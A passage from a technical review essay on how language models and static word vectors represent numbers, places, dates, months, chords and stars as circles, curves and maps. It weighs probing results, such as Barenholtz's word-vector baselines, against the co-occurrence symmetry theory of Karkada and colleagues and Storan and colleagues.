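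More accurate coordinates seem to have done little to improve the models' predictions. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) quotes the researchers' conjecture that the model was already predicting nearly as well as it could. That may be right, but the same result would occur if the model rarely used the coordinates.

Later studies found clearer effects for a different kind of space, the positions of objects described in a prompt. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) steered hidden states along a direction for "above" and got the intended answer in all 100 tests. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), erasing the most important spatial features reduced accuracy by 29% on orientation tasks and by 14.5% on tasks that involve following spatial instructions. Erasing unrelated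 features had almost no effect. These results show that models can use spatial directions, but not that they use latitude and longitude to answer questions about cities.

### How few models each intervention covers

| Study | What the researchers changed | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | The helix for a number or a sum | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | The heads and neurons that add | GPT-J |
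| Zhou and colleagues | Long and short waves | GPT-2 XL |
| Štefánik and colleagues | Waves for the correct answer | Three models |
| Engels and colleagues | Positions on weekday and month circles | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B |
| *Arithmetic in the Wild* | Sums and addition neurons | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Gurnee and colleagues | The curve for character counts | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| *More than Correlation* | Latitude and longitude | Two models |

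No intervention in the table covers more than three models, and the most detailed accounts of addition and month arithmetic each come from a single model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* warns that its mechanism may not exist outside Llama-3.1-8B. The three models in the helix experiments gave different results for the sum, and all three have a single token for each number in the test problems. A model that reads one digit at a time would need extra steps to combine the digits. Mamba, which doesn't use attention, has the same Fourier peaks, but none of these interventions tests whether it uses them to add.

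## How much simple word vectors already contain

A geometry that also appears in vectors made without a deep network can't depend on attention or on many layers of processing. Researchers can check for this using static word vectors, which stay the same in every context. Word2vec starts with random vectors, often with 300 entries each, and adjusts them until each word's vector predicts the words around it well. GloVe first counts how often each pair of words appears close together, then adjusts the vectors until the dot product of any two approximates the logarithm of their count. FastText extends word2vec and can also use the character sequences inside a word.

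Static word vectors are a crude record of how people use words. "Sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit", and researchers usually represent a longer name by averaging the vectors of its words, which discards their order. Static vectors therefore give a lower bound on what word associations can explain. If a linear probe can predict latitude from them, fixed word associations are enough for that level of accuracy. Even if the probe fails, richer associations might be enough, because a language model learns from more text and can distinguish the two senses of "sharp".

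### Round numbers and Fourier peaks

Fu and colleagues found the usual peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in two kinds of simple word vectors, GloVe and fastText. The GloVe result is more informative because GloVe treats 37 and 47 as unrelated symbols, while fastText can use their spelling, including the final 7 they share.

For the raw counts, the researchers replaced each number's embedding with a single value, the number's frequency in the training text. These counts have the same peaks.

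The likely reason is that people prefer round numbers. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection of speech and writing. The number 100 appears 14,819 times, compared with 881 for 99 and 429 for 101. People round quantities they don't know or don't need to state exactly, and they organize things in tens, such as packs and anniversaries. In a statistical model of the numbers from 1 to 1 million, being a multiple of 10 made a number about 12 times as frequent as others of similar size. Especially round numbers, such as 200 and 500, were even more frequent. Being a multiple of 5 added only about 6% to a number's frequency, and the true effect could be zero.

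A preference for multiples of 10 is enough to produce the peaks at 2 and 5 as well. If multiples of 10 were all more common by the same amount, and no other numbers were, the peaks at 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2 would be equally strong. If numbers ending in 5 were also somewhat more common than their neighbours, the peaks at 5 and 2.5 would get stronger and the other three would get weaker. Counts from real text don't fit this pattern exactly, partly because the tokenizer's counts include fragments of longer numbers.

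A number's frequency alone doesn't reveal its last digit. In the British National Corpus, 1 appears 302,676 times and 101 appears 429 times, though both end in 1. Fu and colleagues' linear probes scored at chance on the raw frequencies for every remainder they tested. Probes beat chance on word2vec vectors, which contain more than frequency and were trained on the same text as the researchers' networks. The peaks therefore require neither arithmetic nor a deep network, but they are only part of the number geometry in language models.

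### Places and dates without a network

Researchers knew long before Llama 2 that word statistics contain geographic information. In 2009, Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities using latent semantic analysis, which compresses a table of the words that appear in each document. In 2021, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard found that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 were no better than word2vec at predicting the coordinates of cities. Gurnee and Tegmark cited both studies but noted that such work covered only a few hundred well-known cities, and that the largest model in the 2021 study had 345 million parameters. They did not test static word vectors on their datasets, which were much larger.

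Elan Barenholtz tested static word vectors in *World Properties without World Models*. He used Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, their division into training and test data, and the same kind of linear probe. Depending on the type of vector, R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. For the Llama 2 models, Gurnee and Tegmark had reported 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death.

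Some of the place names themselves contained information about location. About a quarter of the places originally had a state or province in their names, which Gurnee and Tegmark moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". An average of the name's word vectors includes the vector for "Iowa" wherever the word appears. The static scores therefore depend partly on the names, and not only on what people write about each place. Llama 2 has access to the same clue.

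Barenholtz also averaged Llama-2-7B's own token embeddings for each name, before any layer had processed them. R² was 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death, about the same as for static vectors. The model's layers raised these scores to 0.88, 0.88 and 0.78. Reducing the hidden states from 4,096 dimensions to 300 principal components lowered the scores by only 0.01 or 0.02, so the extra dimensions explain little of the improvement over the 300-dimensional static vectors.

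### Countries and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark had worried that their probe might be detecting which country a place is in rather than where it is. Barenholtz measured how accurately country alone predicts coordinates. For each place, he used the average coordinates of the training-data places in its true country as the prediction. This gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama 2 model achieved. Predicting each person's year of death from the average for their century gave an R² that rounds to 1.00. A score of 0.9 is therefore possible without any information about where places lie within a country.

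Barenholtz looked for that finer information by subtracting each group's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlating what was left. Predictions based only on the group would score zero.

| | Latitude within countries | Longitude within countries | Year of death within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

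He concluded that the language models' advantage lies mostly in putting places in the right country and people in the right century.

For dates, this test is weaker than it looks, because a blurred timeline would also score badly. Suppose that a probe reads people's true positions on a timeline, but with random errors unrelated to their century. The expected correlation within centuries is then about

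r = √( wR² / (1 − R² + wR²) )

Here R² is the probe's overall score and w is the share of the variation that lies within centuries, which is only 0.004. The formula gives 0.12 for Llama-2-7B, the same as the measured value, and 0.10 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe, both very close to the measured values. We would therefore expect correlations this low from a timeline that is too blurred to show the order of events within a century.

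The country result holds up better. About 4% of the variation in latitude lies within countries, so a map with random errors should give a correlation of 0.48 for Llama-2-7B and 0.19 for GloVe. Both actual correlations were well below these values, which suggests that the probes rely heavily on country membership.

But Llama 2's hidden states encode more than which country a place is in. Barenholtz removed everything from them that a linear map could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. This probe was useless for predicting coordinates on a world scale, but it ordered places within their countries better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what static vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Some of this finer geographic information may still reflect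 which smaller region, such as a US state, a place is in.

Barenholtz also trained probes with one continent left out of the training data. For every type of vector, the predictions for the missing continents were worse than guessing the average coordinates. Llama-2-7B had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and GloVe had −0.52 and −0.89. This is a problem for the claim that a linear probe recovers a world map, though it doesn't rule out a map with a different shape. If the model represents the Earth as a globe, a linear rule for longitude learned without the Americas would probably fail there.

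When he instead left out long periods of history, the language models did slightly better than guessing the average, with an R² of 0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama 2. All the static vectors did worse than guessing the average.

### One vector for each Wikipedia article

Averaging the vectors of the words in a name can't distinguish two people called John Smith. Barenholtz therefore tested Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. Training adjusts an article's vector to predict the words around links to that article, as well as the other articles it is linked with. Wikipedia2Vec had vectors for 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures, and the table compares all methods on those names only.

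| | Latitude R² | Longitude R² | Typical error (km) | Year of death R² | Typical error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

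*Typical errors are medians.*

The article vectors match Pythia's R² on places and come within 0.02 of Llama 2's on year of death, a gap small enough to be chance. Much of what the Transformers' layers add could therefore be identifying which place or person a name refers to.

The article vectors match Pythia less closely when error is measured in kilometres. Pythia's median error is 1,192 km, and the article vectors' is more than twice that. This difference is hard to see in R², which squares the errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong side of the world can cancel out good accuracy elsewhere.

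The article vectors also have two advantages over a language model. Barenholtz gave them the right article for each name, and they were trained on Wikipedia's links as well as its words. Links are a strong clue to geography, since an article about a town often links to its region and neighbouring towns. The improvement from 0.61 to 0.79 for latitude therefore can't all be attributed to word association. Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison isn't equal, and presents the article vectors as proof that fixed associations can support most of the probe's performance once each name has been matched to the right article.

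### World model or word association

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or coherent representations that reflect the real world. They took the accuracy of their probes as evidence for coherent representations and concluded that the models have the "basic ingredients of a world model". Barenholtz argues that this accuracy can't decide between the two, because static word vectors are a clear case of superficial statistics and support much of the same decoding. Such statistics can reflect location and date because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, and writers describe people from one century using the vocabulary of that period. He concludes that decoding hasn't shown that language models have a world model, but he doesn't claim that they lack one.

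Part of the disagreement is about whether a representation of places can be both word association and a map. If the way people write about places reflects where those places are, a learner that compresses those patterns could end up with something that works as a map, so showing that the result came from word association wouldn't rule out a map.

Defenders of the world-model reading can also point to experiments that static vectors can't reproduce. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts saying that a famous work "was written in 19" and held the neuron at different values, which changed the decade the model predicted for the one song, one film and one book they tested. A static vector has no later computation to influence, so Barenholtz's comparison doesn't apply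 to this result. But three titles are a small sample, and the neuron could affect the answer without being part of a coherent timeline.

Barenholtz tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, which dates from 2023, so newer and larger models might have finer maps or do better on missing continents. His comparison also can't isolate the cause of the remaining gap between static vectors and language models, because the two differ in training text, objective and design.

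The results favour the training text as the cause of the shared geometry, whether or not language models have world models. Word-vector methods, which use no attention or stacked layers, recover about half the variation in coordinates and dates, so at least that much information is available in how people use words.

Barenholtz proposes testing cases in which a place's described location conflicts with the one suggested by its name and the surrounding words. For example, a passage could put a town with a French name in Peru but mention mostly French food and customs. An average of word vectors would probably place the town near France. If a language model's hidden state placed it in Peru, this simple kind of word association could not explain the result.

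## How word co-occurrence can produce circles, curves and maps

Karkada and colleagues show mathematically why months form a circle and years form a curve. They derive both shapes from the table of word associations that word-vector methods compress. If the association between two words depends only on how far apart their dates or places are, compressing the table gives the words coordinates that vary as waves across those dates or places. Plotted together, these coordinates form circles, curves and maps.

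### From word counts to vectors

Let P_ij be the probability that two words picked from nearby positions in a text are i and j, and let P_i be the probability of picking word i on its own. If the two words were unrelated, P_ij would equal P_i × P_j. The normalized co-occurrence matrix, M*, measures how far each pair departs from this:

M*(i, j) = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

An entry is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they do so three times as often. Entries lie between −2 and 2. They are close to pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of word association defined as the logarithm of P_ij / (P_i P_j).

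Word2vec adjusts its vectors so that words that often appear together have large dot products. In a 2025 paper, some of the same researchers showed that this is approximately the same as minimizing

‖WWᵀ − M*‖²

Each row of W is one word's vector, so WWᵀ is the table of dot products between all pairs of words. Training makes this table as close to M* as possible, but the match can't be exact because there are 25,000 words and each vector has only a few hundred entries.

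The best approximation comes from the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector assigns each word i a value φ(i) such that multiplying the list of values by M* only scales it by a factor λ, the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector contributes λ · φ(i) · φ(j) to the entry for words i and j, and these contributions add up to M*. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues account for most of M*, so a model with limited dimensions can best approximate it by keeping only those. Word i's position along each retained direction is √λ · φ(i).

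The propositions that follow assume that the vectors have enough entries to reproduce M* in full. The dot products among the twelve months' vectors then equal the 12-by-12 block of M* for those months, so the calculation does not need the rest of the vocabulary.

### Four seasons on a circle

A small example shows how a table of associations becomes a circle. Suppose that the seasons have these entries in M*:

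| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Opposite seasons appear together exactly as often as they would by chance, and neighbouring seasons about 1.7 times as often. Principal component analysis first subtracts the average vector, which here lowers every entry by 0.5, so the row for winter becomes (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0).

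The list (1, 0, −1, 0) is an eigenvector of the new table with eigenvalue 1, because multiplying it by the table returns the same list. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) also has an eigenvalue of 1, and the remaining eigenvalues are 0. Scaling both lists to length 1 puts winter at (0.71, 0), spring at (0, 0.71), summer at (−0.71, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.71). The four seasons are evenly spaced around a circle, in order, although the table contains only association strengths. As a check, the dot product of winter with itself is 0.5, with spring 0, and with summer −0.5.

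Small changes to the table bend the circle. If opposite seasons had an entry of 0.1 instead of 0, the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) would gain an eigenvalue of 0.1. Winter and summer would then sit slightly above the plane of the circle and spring and autumn slightly below it, forming a saddle. Researchers call this shape a "Pringle", after the crisp. Months have the same shape when plotted in three dimensions.

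A larger change can hide the circle. Suppose writers mostly contrasted summer with winter and spring with autumn, so that the row for winter was (1, 0, 0.5, 0). The alternating pattern would then have the largest eigenvalue, 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the two lists that make the circle. A plot of the leading component would put winter and summer together at one end. A circle therefore appears in the top two components only if the table is regular and the association weakens with distance.

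### Why symmetry produces waves

The seasons table has translation symmetry, meaning each entry depends only on the distance between the two words. For months, this would give January and March the same entry as June and August. The matrix can then be described by a single function of distance, C, which Karkada and colleagues call the co-occurrence kernel.

Waves are eigenvectors of any such matrix. Take a wave that has the value cos(kx) at position x, where k sets its frequency. When the matrix multiplies this wave, the words at a distance a on either side of x contribute

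C(a) · [cos(k(x + a)) + cos(k(x − a))] = 2C(a) · cos(ka) · cos(kx)

The coefficient of cos(kx) is the same for every x, so summing over all distances gives back the same wave multiplied by a constant. A sine wave of the same frequency is multiplied by the same constant, so sines and cosines come in pairs with equal eigenvalues. Plotting one against the other puts each word on a circle, at (cos kx, sin kx) up to a common scale.

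This calculation is exact only for evenly spaced words on a closed loop, such as the months, because every word must have a neighbour on both sides. It also works only for waves that fit a whole number of times around the loop. Karkada and colleagues prove the general version, for loops in any number of dimensions, in their Proposition 1.

They also suggest why text might have the symmetry. In their model, each word i is most common at a particular time of year, tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

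P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

The function g peaks at zero and averages to zero over the year. If the time of year is all that connects two words, averaging over the year gives

P_ij = P_i P_j · (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

K is the average of g(t − tᵢ) · g(t − tⱼ), which depends only on the gap between the two words' seasons, so translation symmetry follows without a separate assumption about months. This requires every word to have the same seasonal profile, which isn't true of real words. For example, "Christmas" surely has a sharper peak than "harvest". The model covers all seasonal words, so the circle doesn't have to depend on direct links between months.

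### How large each circle is

Symmetry determines the shape of the waves but not their size, which depends on the kernel. Karkada and colleagues found that in Wikipedia, the association between two months falls roughly exponentially with the gap between them. They measure position on a scale from −1 to 1, so six months is one unit. The kernel is exp(−|Δx|/σ), summed over every way around the year, because April is three months after one January and nine months before the next. The parameter σ is the distance over which the association falls to 37% of its starting value.

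For this kernel, the wave that goes around n times a year has an amplitude proportional to

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)), where kₙ = πn

The formula is exact in the limit of many closely spaced points. If σ is 0.5 (three months), the amplitudes for n = 1, 2 and 3 are 0.54, 0.30 and 0.21. The slowest wave is always the largest, so the first two principal components show the months going once around a circle. The next two components form a smaller circle that the months go around twice, with January and July at the same point. Adding the third component to the main circle gives the saddle.

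### Years have two ends

Historical years don't form a loop. With the years 1700 to 2020, for example, the year 1700 has neighbours on only one side. Proposition 1 doesn't apply, but for an exponential kernel Karkada and colleagues could still solve the problem exactly, in the limit of closely spaced years. The eigenvectors are again sines and cosines, although the cosines have a constant subtracted so that they average to zero. The amplitude formula is the same. The difference is in the frequencies, which now have to satisfy

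tan k = −σk for the sines

tan k = k / (1 + σ(1 + σ)k²) for the cosines

Conditions at the two ends of the range determine the waves' frequencies, which are not whole-number multiples of a basic frequency. For the years 1700 to 2020, with σ = 0.5 (80 years), the slowest sine completes 0.73 of a cycle and the slowest cosine completes 1.11. Plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe with the middle years at the top and the two ends turned slightly inward. The remaining waves are faster and smaller, so they add ripples to the horseshoe in further dimensions. Researchers had already seen such rippled curves in language models.

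The same theory therefore gives a closed circle for months and an open, rippled curve for years, the only difference being that months repeat in a cycle.

### Maps and linear probes

Places vary in two dimensions, so their waves do too, and the slowest waves change gradually from one side of the map to the other. US states are unevenly spaced, so there is no formula for their eigenvectors, and Karkada and colleagues calculated them numerically for the 48 contiguous states. They assumed only that the association between two states falls exponentially with the distance between their centres. The leading eigenvectors varied slowly across the country, some roughly from east to west and others from north to south.

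Slow waves also explain why linear probes work. A probe that predicts position from the first few components adds up waves to approximate a straight line. On a closed loop, this sum is the Fourier series for f(x) = x. The slowest sine accounts for 61% of the variation in position, the first five for 89%, and the first ten for 94%. The remaining error comes from leaving out the faster waves.

Karkada and colleagues turn this into a general limit in their Proposition 4. For a probe that uses the top r components to read positions in D dimensions, the squared error, as a share of the total variation, is at most

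ε² ≤ (6/π²) / ((r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2)

Here V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in D dimensions, which is 2 for a line and π for a plane. For large r, this limit shrinks in proportion to r^(−1/D). Halving the limit therefore takes twice as many components for dates and four times as many for a map.

A sequence with two ends needs fewer components than a loop, because position in a loop jumps from 1 back to −1 where the ends meet. With σ = 0.5, the first component alone predicts the year with an R² of about 0.92.

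Proposition 4 describes the best possible fit to a complete set of points. It doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on some places will work on others, so it is compatible with the failure of Barenholtz's probes on continents missing from their training data.

### How well real text fits

Karkada and colleagues measured co-occurrence among the 25,000 most common words in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, counting pairs up to 16 words apart. The block of M* for the months was close to symmetric, and the average entry at each distance between months followed the exponential kernel closely, except on the diagonal, which holds each month's association with itself. This exception doesn't affect the result, because adding the same amount to every diagonal entry raises all the eigenvalues equally and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

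In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured how closely the months follow the rule in text8, a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. Replacing each entry in the months' block with the average for its distance preserved 87% of the variation, so distance explains most of the differences between pairs of months. Exact symmetry would give each circle two equal eigenvalues, but the main circle had 2.17 and 1.59, and the smaller one had 0.88 and 0.76.

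Storan and colleagues then compared the predicted position of each month with its actual position in the first four components. The average cosine similarity was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. They rotated the prediction to fit the data, which produces some agreement by chance, so they repeated the procedure with the month labels shuffled and got an average of 0.35.

The word "may" occurs 19,115 times in text8, about six times as often as any other month, mostly as a verb. Storan and colleagues therefore kept only the 3,129 cases that were next to another month or had digits in the right places for a date. Before this filtering, the average similarity was 0.90. Karkada and colleagues instead left May out when they calculated the principal components.

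In the data on years, the main departures from symmetry occur around the two world wars. Wikipedia discusses the war years so heavily that the curve has visible kinks there, but its overall shape still matched the prediction. Karkada and colleagues also trained linear probes on 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020 and tested them on the rest. As the probes gained components, their error on the training years fell at the predicted rate. Their error on the other years rose sharply when the number of components reached 60, which is common when a regression without any penalty has as many inputs as examples. Adding a penalty on large weights removed the rise.

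These tests of word vectors are narrower than they look, because both groups calculated their vectors directly from the eigenvectors of M* instead of running word2vec. A circle also follows mathematically once the months' block is known to be nearly symmetric, so the new empirical finding is the symmetry of the text.

The simplest proofs also assume that M* has no negative eigenvalues, which is false for real text. In Wikipedia, it has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Word2vec can still learn the corresponding patterns because it has a second set of vectors for context words, but it then treats a negative eigenvalue as if it were positive. Karkada and colleagues prove a version of their results that allows for this. Their fitted kernels don't allow for it, so the kernels usually give the wrong overall size for the waves, although the frequencies and relative sizes appear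 to be right.

### From word vectors to Gemma

The proofs cover only word-embedding models, so Karkada and colleagues tested whether the predictions also hold for two Google models. They recorded the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, for months, years and US states in short prompts such as "The month of the year is January". They tested EmbeddingGemma, an embedding model with 308 million parameters, only on US states.

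Gemma's months formed a circle, its years formed an open curve, and the leading patterns for the states in both models varied slowly across the country. The researchers had estimated the kernels for months and years from Wikipedia and did not adjust them to fit Gemma, so this is a prediction about a different kind of model. But the comparison relies mainly on how similar the plots look and involves two models from one family, so it can't show that the theory explains differences or similarities between, say, Llama and Qwen.

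Gemma also had structure that the theory doesn't predict. The model splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had unusually similar hidden states. For US state names, the strongest pattern in Gemma separated two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from one-token names. The researchers left that pattern out of their comparison because it reflects the tokenizer rather than geography.

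The word "May" is the clearest example of what a language model adds. When the researchers gave Gemma the names of the months with no other text, "May" was out of place on the circle at every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", it started out of place but moved towards its proper position as the layers processed the context. A theory of fixed vectors can explain the circle and the misplaced "May", but not the correction. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge this and say that no one has yet built a theory of how context changes the geometry.

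The theory may also carry over to language models. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models learned simple associations between pairs of tokens before more complex patterns, so later learning might build on a geometry that the pairwise statistics had already created. This link is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof.

### Bach's chords

Storan and colleagues extend the result from shifting every month by the same amount to any symmetry group, which is a set of moves that can be combined and reversed. If applying a move to both words in a pair never changes their entry in M*, the vectors are built from the group's irreducible representations, the smallest sets of patterns that the moves mix only with one another. For example, shifting the months turns the once-a-year sine and cosine each into a combination of the two, so they form one such set.

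The 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords of Western music, have a richer symmetry. Transposition moves a chord up or down the scale. Inversion turns its intervals upside down, which changes major chords into minor ones and vice versa. Inverting a chord and then transposing it can give a different result from transposing it and then inverting it. The original theory does not cover chords because the order of these moves matters.

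Storan and colleagues counted which chords occur near each other in 371 chorales by Bach. They assumed that each entry in the table depends only on how its two chords are related by transposition and inversion, which reduces the 300 distinct entries to 19. These 19 values explained 82% of the variation, and none of 2,000 random relabelings of the chords explained nearly as much. The leading plane of the resulting vectors showed the circle of fifths, the standard diagram that places each key next to the keys most closely related to it. Predicted and actual positions had an average similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled labels.

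Bach's chords show that symmetry can produce a circle even when co-occurrence does not simply fall with distance in pitch. C major and G major are seven semitones apart, more than half of the twelve-semitone octave, but they are neighbours on the circle because Bach often used them together. Going up one semitone moves a chord 150° around the circle. So when the chords are in order of pitch, the largest wave is a fast one, unlike the waves for months and years.

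The circle of fifths also appeared in ChordBERT, a small Transformer trained on chord sequences, with a similarity of 0.91. The researchers used layer 3 because its leading components had the pattern they were looking for, and they estimated the kernel from the model's own hidden states. The result therefore shows that ChordBERT has the symmetry, but not that the symmetry came from the co-occurrence of chords.

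### Waves on the night sky

Berdnikov and Liokumovich found a sphere of stars and constellations in language models but left open whether word co-occurrence could explain it. Storan and colleagues investigated this question using the same hidden states.

If the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere. The three harmonics of degree 1 are the ordinary coordinates x, y and z, so plotting them gives a sphere. The five harmonics of degree 2 and seven of degree 3 vary more rapidly across the sky. If closer objects are more strongly associated, the model's components should come in order of degree, with the three of degree 1 followed by the five of degree 2.

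In Mistral Large 2, the first four components were mainly degree 1, the next four were mainly degree 2, and degree 3 followed. Degree 1 had four components instead of three because the first component mostly separates stars from constellations. Storan and colleagues found a strong harmonic pattern in five of the seven models.

| Model | Variation in similarity explained by angle | Match between top three components and degree 1 | Harmonic pattern |
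|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.58 | 0.94 | Strong |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.49 | 0.91 | Strong |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.48 | 0.91 | Strong |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.87 | Strong |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.91 | Strong |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.24 | 0.84 | Borderline |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.07 | 0.64 | Weak |

*Results from Storan and colleagues, at the layer of each model where positions in the sky are easiest to decode. For both scores, 1 is the maximum.*

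Storan and colleagues present this as a correction, saying that the representation is made of spherical harmonics rather than a sphere. The two descriptions are compatible, because the degree-1 harmonics form the sphere. The new discovery is the finer patterns of degree 2 and above, which play the same role as the ripples on the curve of years.

Any set of vectors whose similarities depend only on angle will have spherical harmonics as its components, whatever the cause, so the harmonics don't show that the sphere came from text. The prompts are another possible cause. Each prompt was a question about what was close to an object, so two neighbouring stars would call for similar answers, and their hidden states might be similar for that reason.

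To connect the sphere with text, Storan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 24 old astronomy books. They kept the four in which the association between two objects correlated significantly with the cosine of the angle between them. In these books, which total 131,000 tokens, the positions predicted from degree-1 harmonics had an average similarity of 0.55 with the actual positions, compared with 0.22 when the objects were shuffled.

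This test is partly circular. Degree-1 harmonics produce a table of associations proportional to the cosine of the angle, so choosing books for that correlation largely guarantees the result. The degree-2 harmonics are a fairer test because the researchers did not select for them directly. Their similarity was 0.39, only slightly above the shuffled versions' 95th percentile of 0.35.

The text8 sample, which is 130 times as large as the four books, had no such correlation. Many star names, such as "Peacock" and "Mimosa", have other meanings, and those meanings dominate the counts. Storan and colleagues estimate from simulations that 32 to 64 times as much stargazing text, or roughly 4 to 8 million tokens, would give a sphere as clear as the one in Mistral Large 2. They think the model's training data plausibly included that much. If so, the model must also have separated the astronomical meanings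 of these names from the others, which simple word counts can't do.

### An explanation based on distance alone

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* derives similar shapes without mentioning co-occurrence. It assumes that each value of a concept, such as a date, has its own direction in the model, and that the directions change continuously with the value. It also assumes that the cosine similarity of two nearby directions depends only on the distance between their values. It proves that distances along the curve formed by these directions are proportional to distances between the values. Under these assumptions, a loop of dates must become a loop of vectors, although that loop may bend through many dimensions.

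The paper suggests that a model might learn a bent curve because it is useful, whereas Karkada and colleagues' theory treats the bends as a by-product of compressing the statistics. A later layer that takes a weighted sum of a straight line's coordinates can only compute a straight-line function of the date. If the line bends into more dimensions, weighted sums can compute more complicated functions. This argument is closer to the task explanation, but the paper offers it as a working hypothesis and does not test it.

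Its measurements challenge translation symmetry more directly. In an OpenAI embedding model, distances along the loop of calendar dates had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them. Years in GPT-2 small fitted log(2019 − year) rather than an even scale, with a correlation of 0.99, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this logarithmic scale, the decade from 1980 to 1990 is more than three times as long as that from 1900 to 1910. If co-occurrence depended only on the number of years between two dates, the two decades would be the same length.

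Karkada and colleagues could accommodate this by measuring distance on the logarithmic scale, since their theory allows any coordinate. The years would then be unevenly spaced, so their formula for the curve would no longer apply, though slow waves would probably still come first. But a theory is harder to test if researchers can choose the scale after seeing the result. Counting how often pairs of years occur together in text like GPT-2's training data could show whether co-occurrence already follows the logarithmic scale.

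### Why numbers favour period 10

Karkada and colleagues treat the number line, like historical years, as an evenly spaced sequence with two ends. Their formula would then place numbers on a rippled curve made of waves whose amplitudes shrink steadily as their frequency rises. This fits the line for magnitude that researchers have found in language models, but not the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, because an exponential kernel gives no extra amplitude to a period of 10 compared with 9 or 11.

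The theory could be extended with an idea from Bach's chords, that a fast wave can be the largest if words some distance apart are strongly associated. For numbers, that would mean extra association between pairs that differ by a multiple of 10, such as 7 and 17. If every such pair among 0 to 999 had an extra b in M*, the eigenvalues of the waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2 would each increase by 100b. This would give each last digit its own position, but it would also produce a peak at period 3.33, which GPT-2 XL lacks, so the real pattern of association would have to be more complicated.

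Another possibility is that round numbers tend to appear near other round numbers, as in a list of prices at 20, 50 and 100. This would break translation symmetry, because 20 and 50 would occur together more often than 27 and 57, although both pairs are 30 apart. It would add a single pattern that separates the multiples of 10 from all other numbers. That pattern has peaks at the same five periods, but it can't help a probe distinguish numbers ending in 7 from numbers ending in 8. Both possibilities are inferences from the mathematics, and Karkada and colleagues tested neither.

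The peaks may also have a cause outside the theory. M* divides out how common each word is, so a number's overall frequency does not affect its predicted vector. But Fu and colleagues replaced every number in a Transformer's training text with one drawn at random according to overall frequency, and still found the usual peaks. Frequency alone can therefore produce peaks in a trained network. Fu and colleagues attribute the shared peaks to the training data and tokenization that models have in common.

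The preference for round numbers could therefore act through frequency, co-occurrence or both. Researchers could separate these by calculating M* for the numbers 0 to 999 and averaging its entries over all pairs with the same difference. Higher averages at differences of 10, 20 and 30 would show that the pattern is present in co-occurrence even after frequency has been divided out.

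## What happens when signals are removed from the text

Researchers can test which features of the text produce the geometry by altering the text in a specific way and retraining the same model. Fu and colleagues did this for numbers. They trained a Transformer with about 320 million parameters from scratch under ten conditions, each time on roughly 9.4 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They used the Muon optimizer throughout, and Llama-3's tokenizer.

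### Four ways to damage the numbers

Suppose that a page in the training text mentions "a 12-month contract with 30 days' notice".

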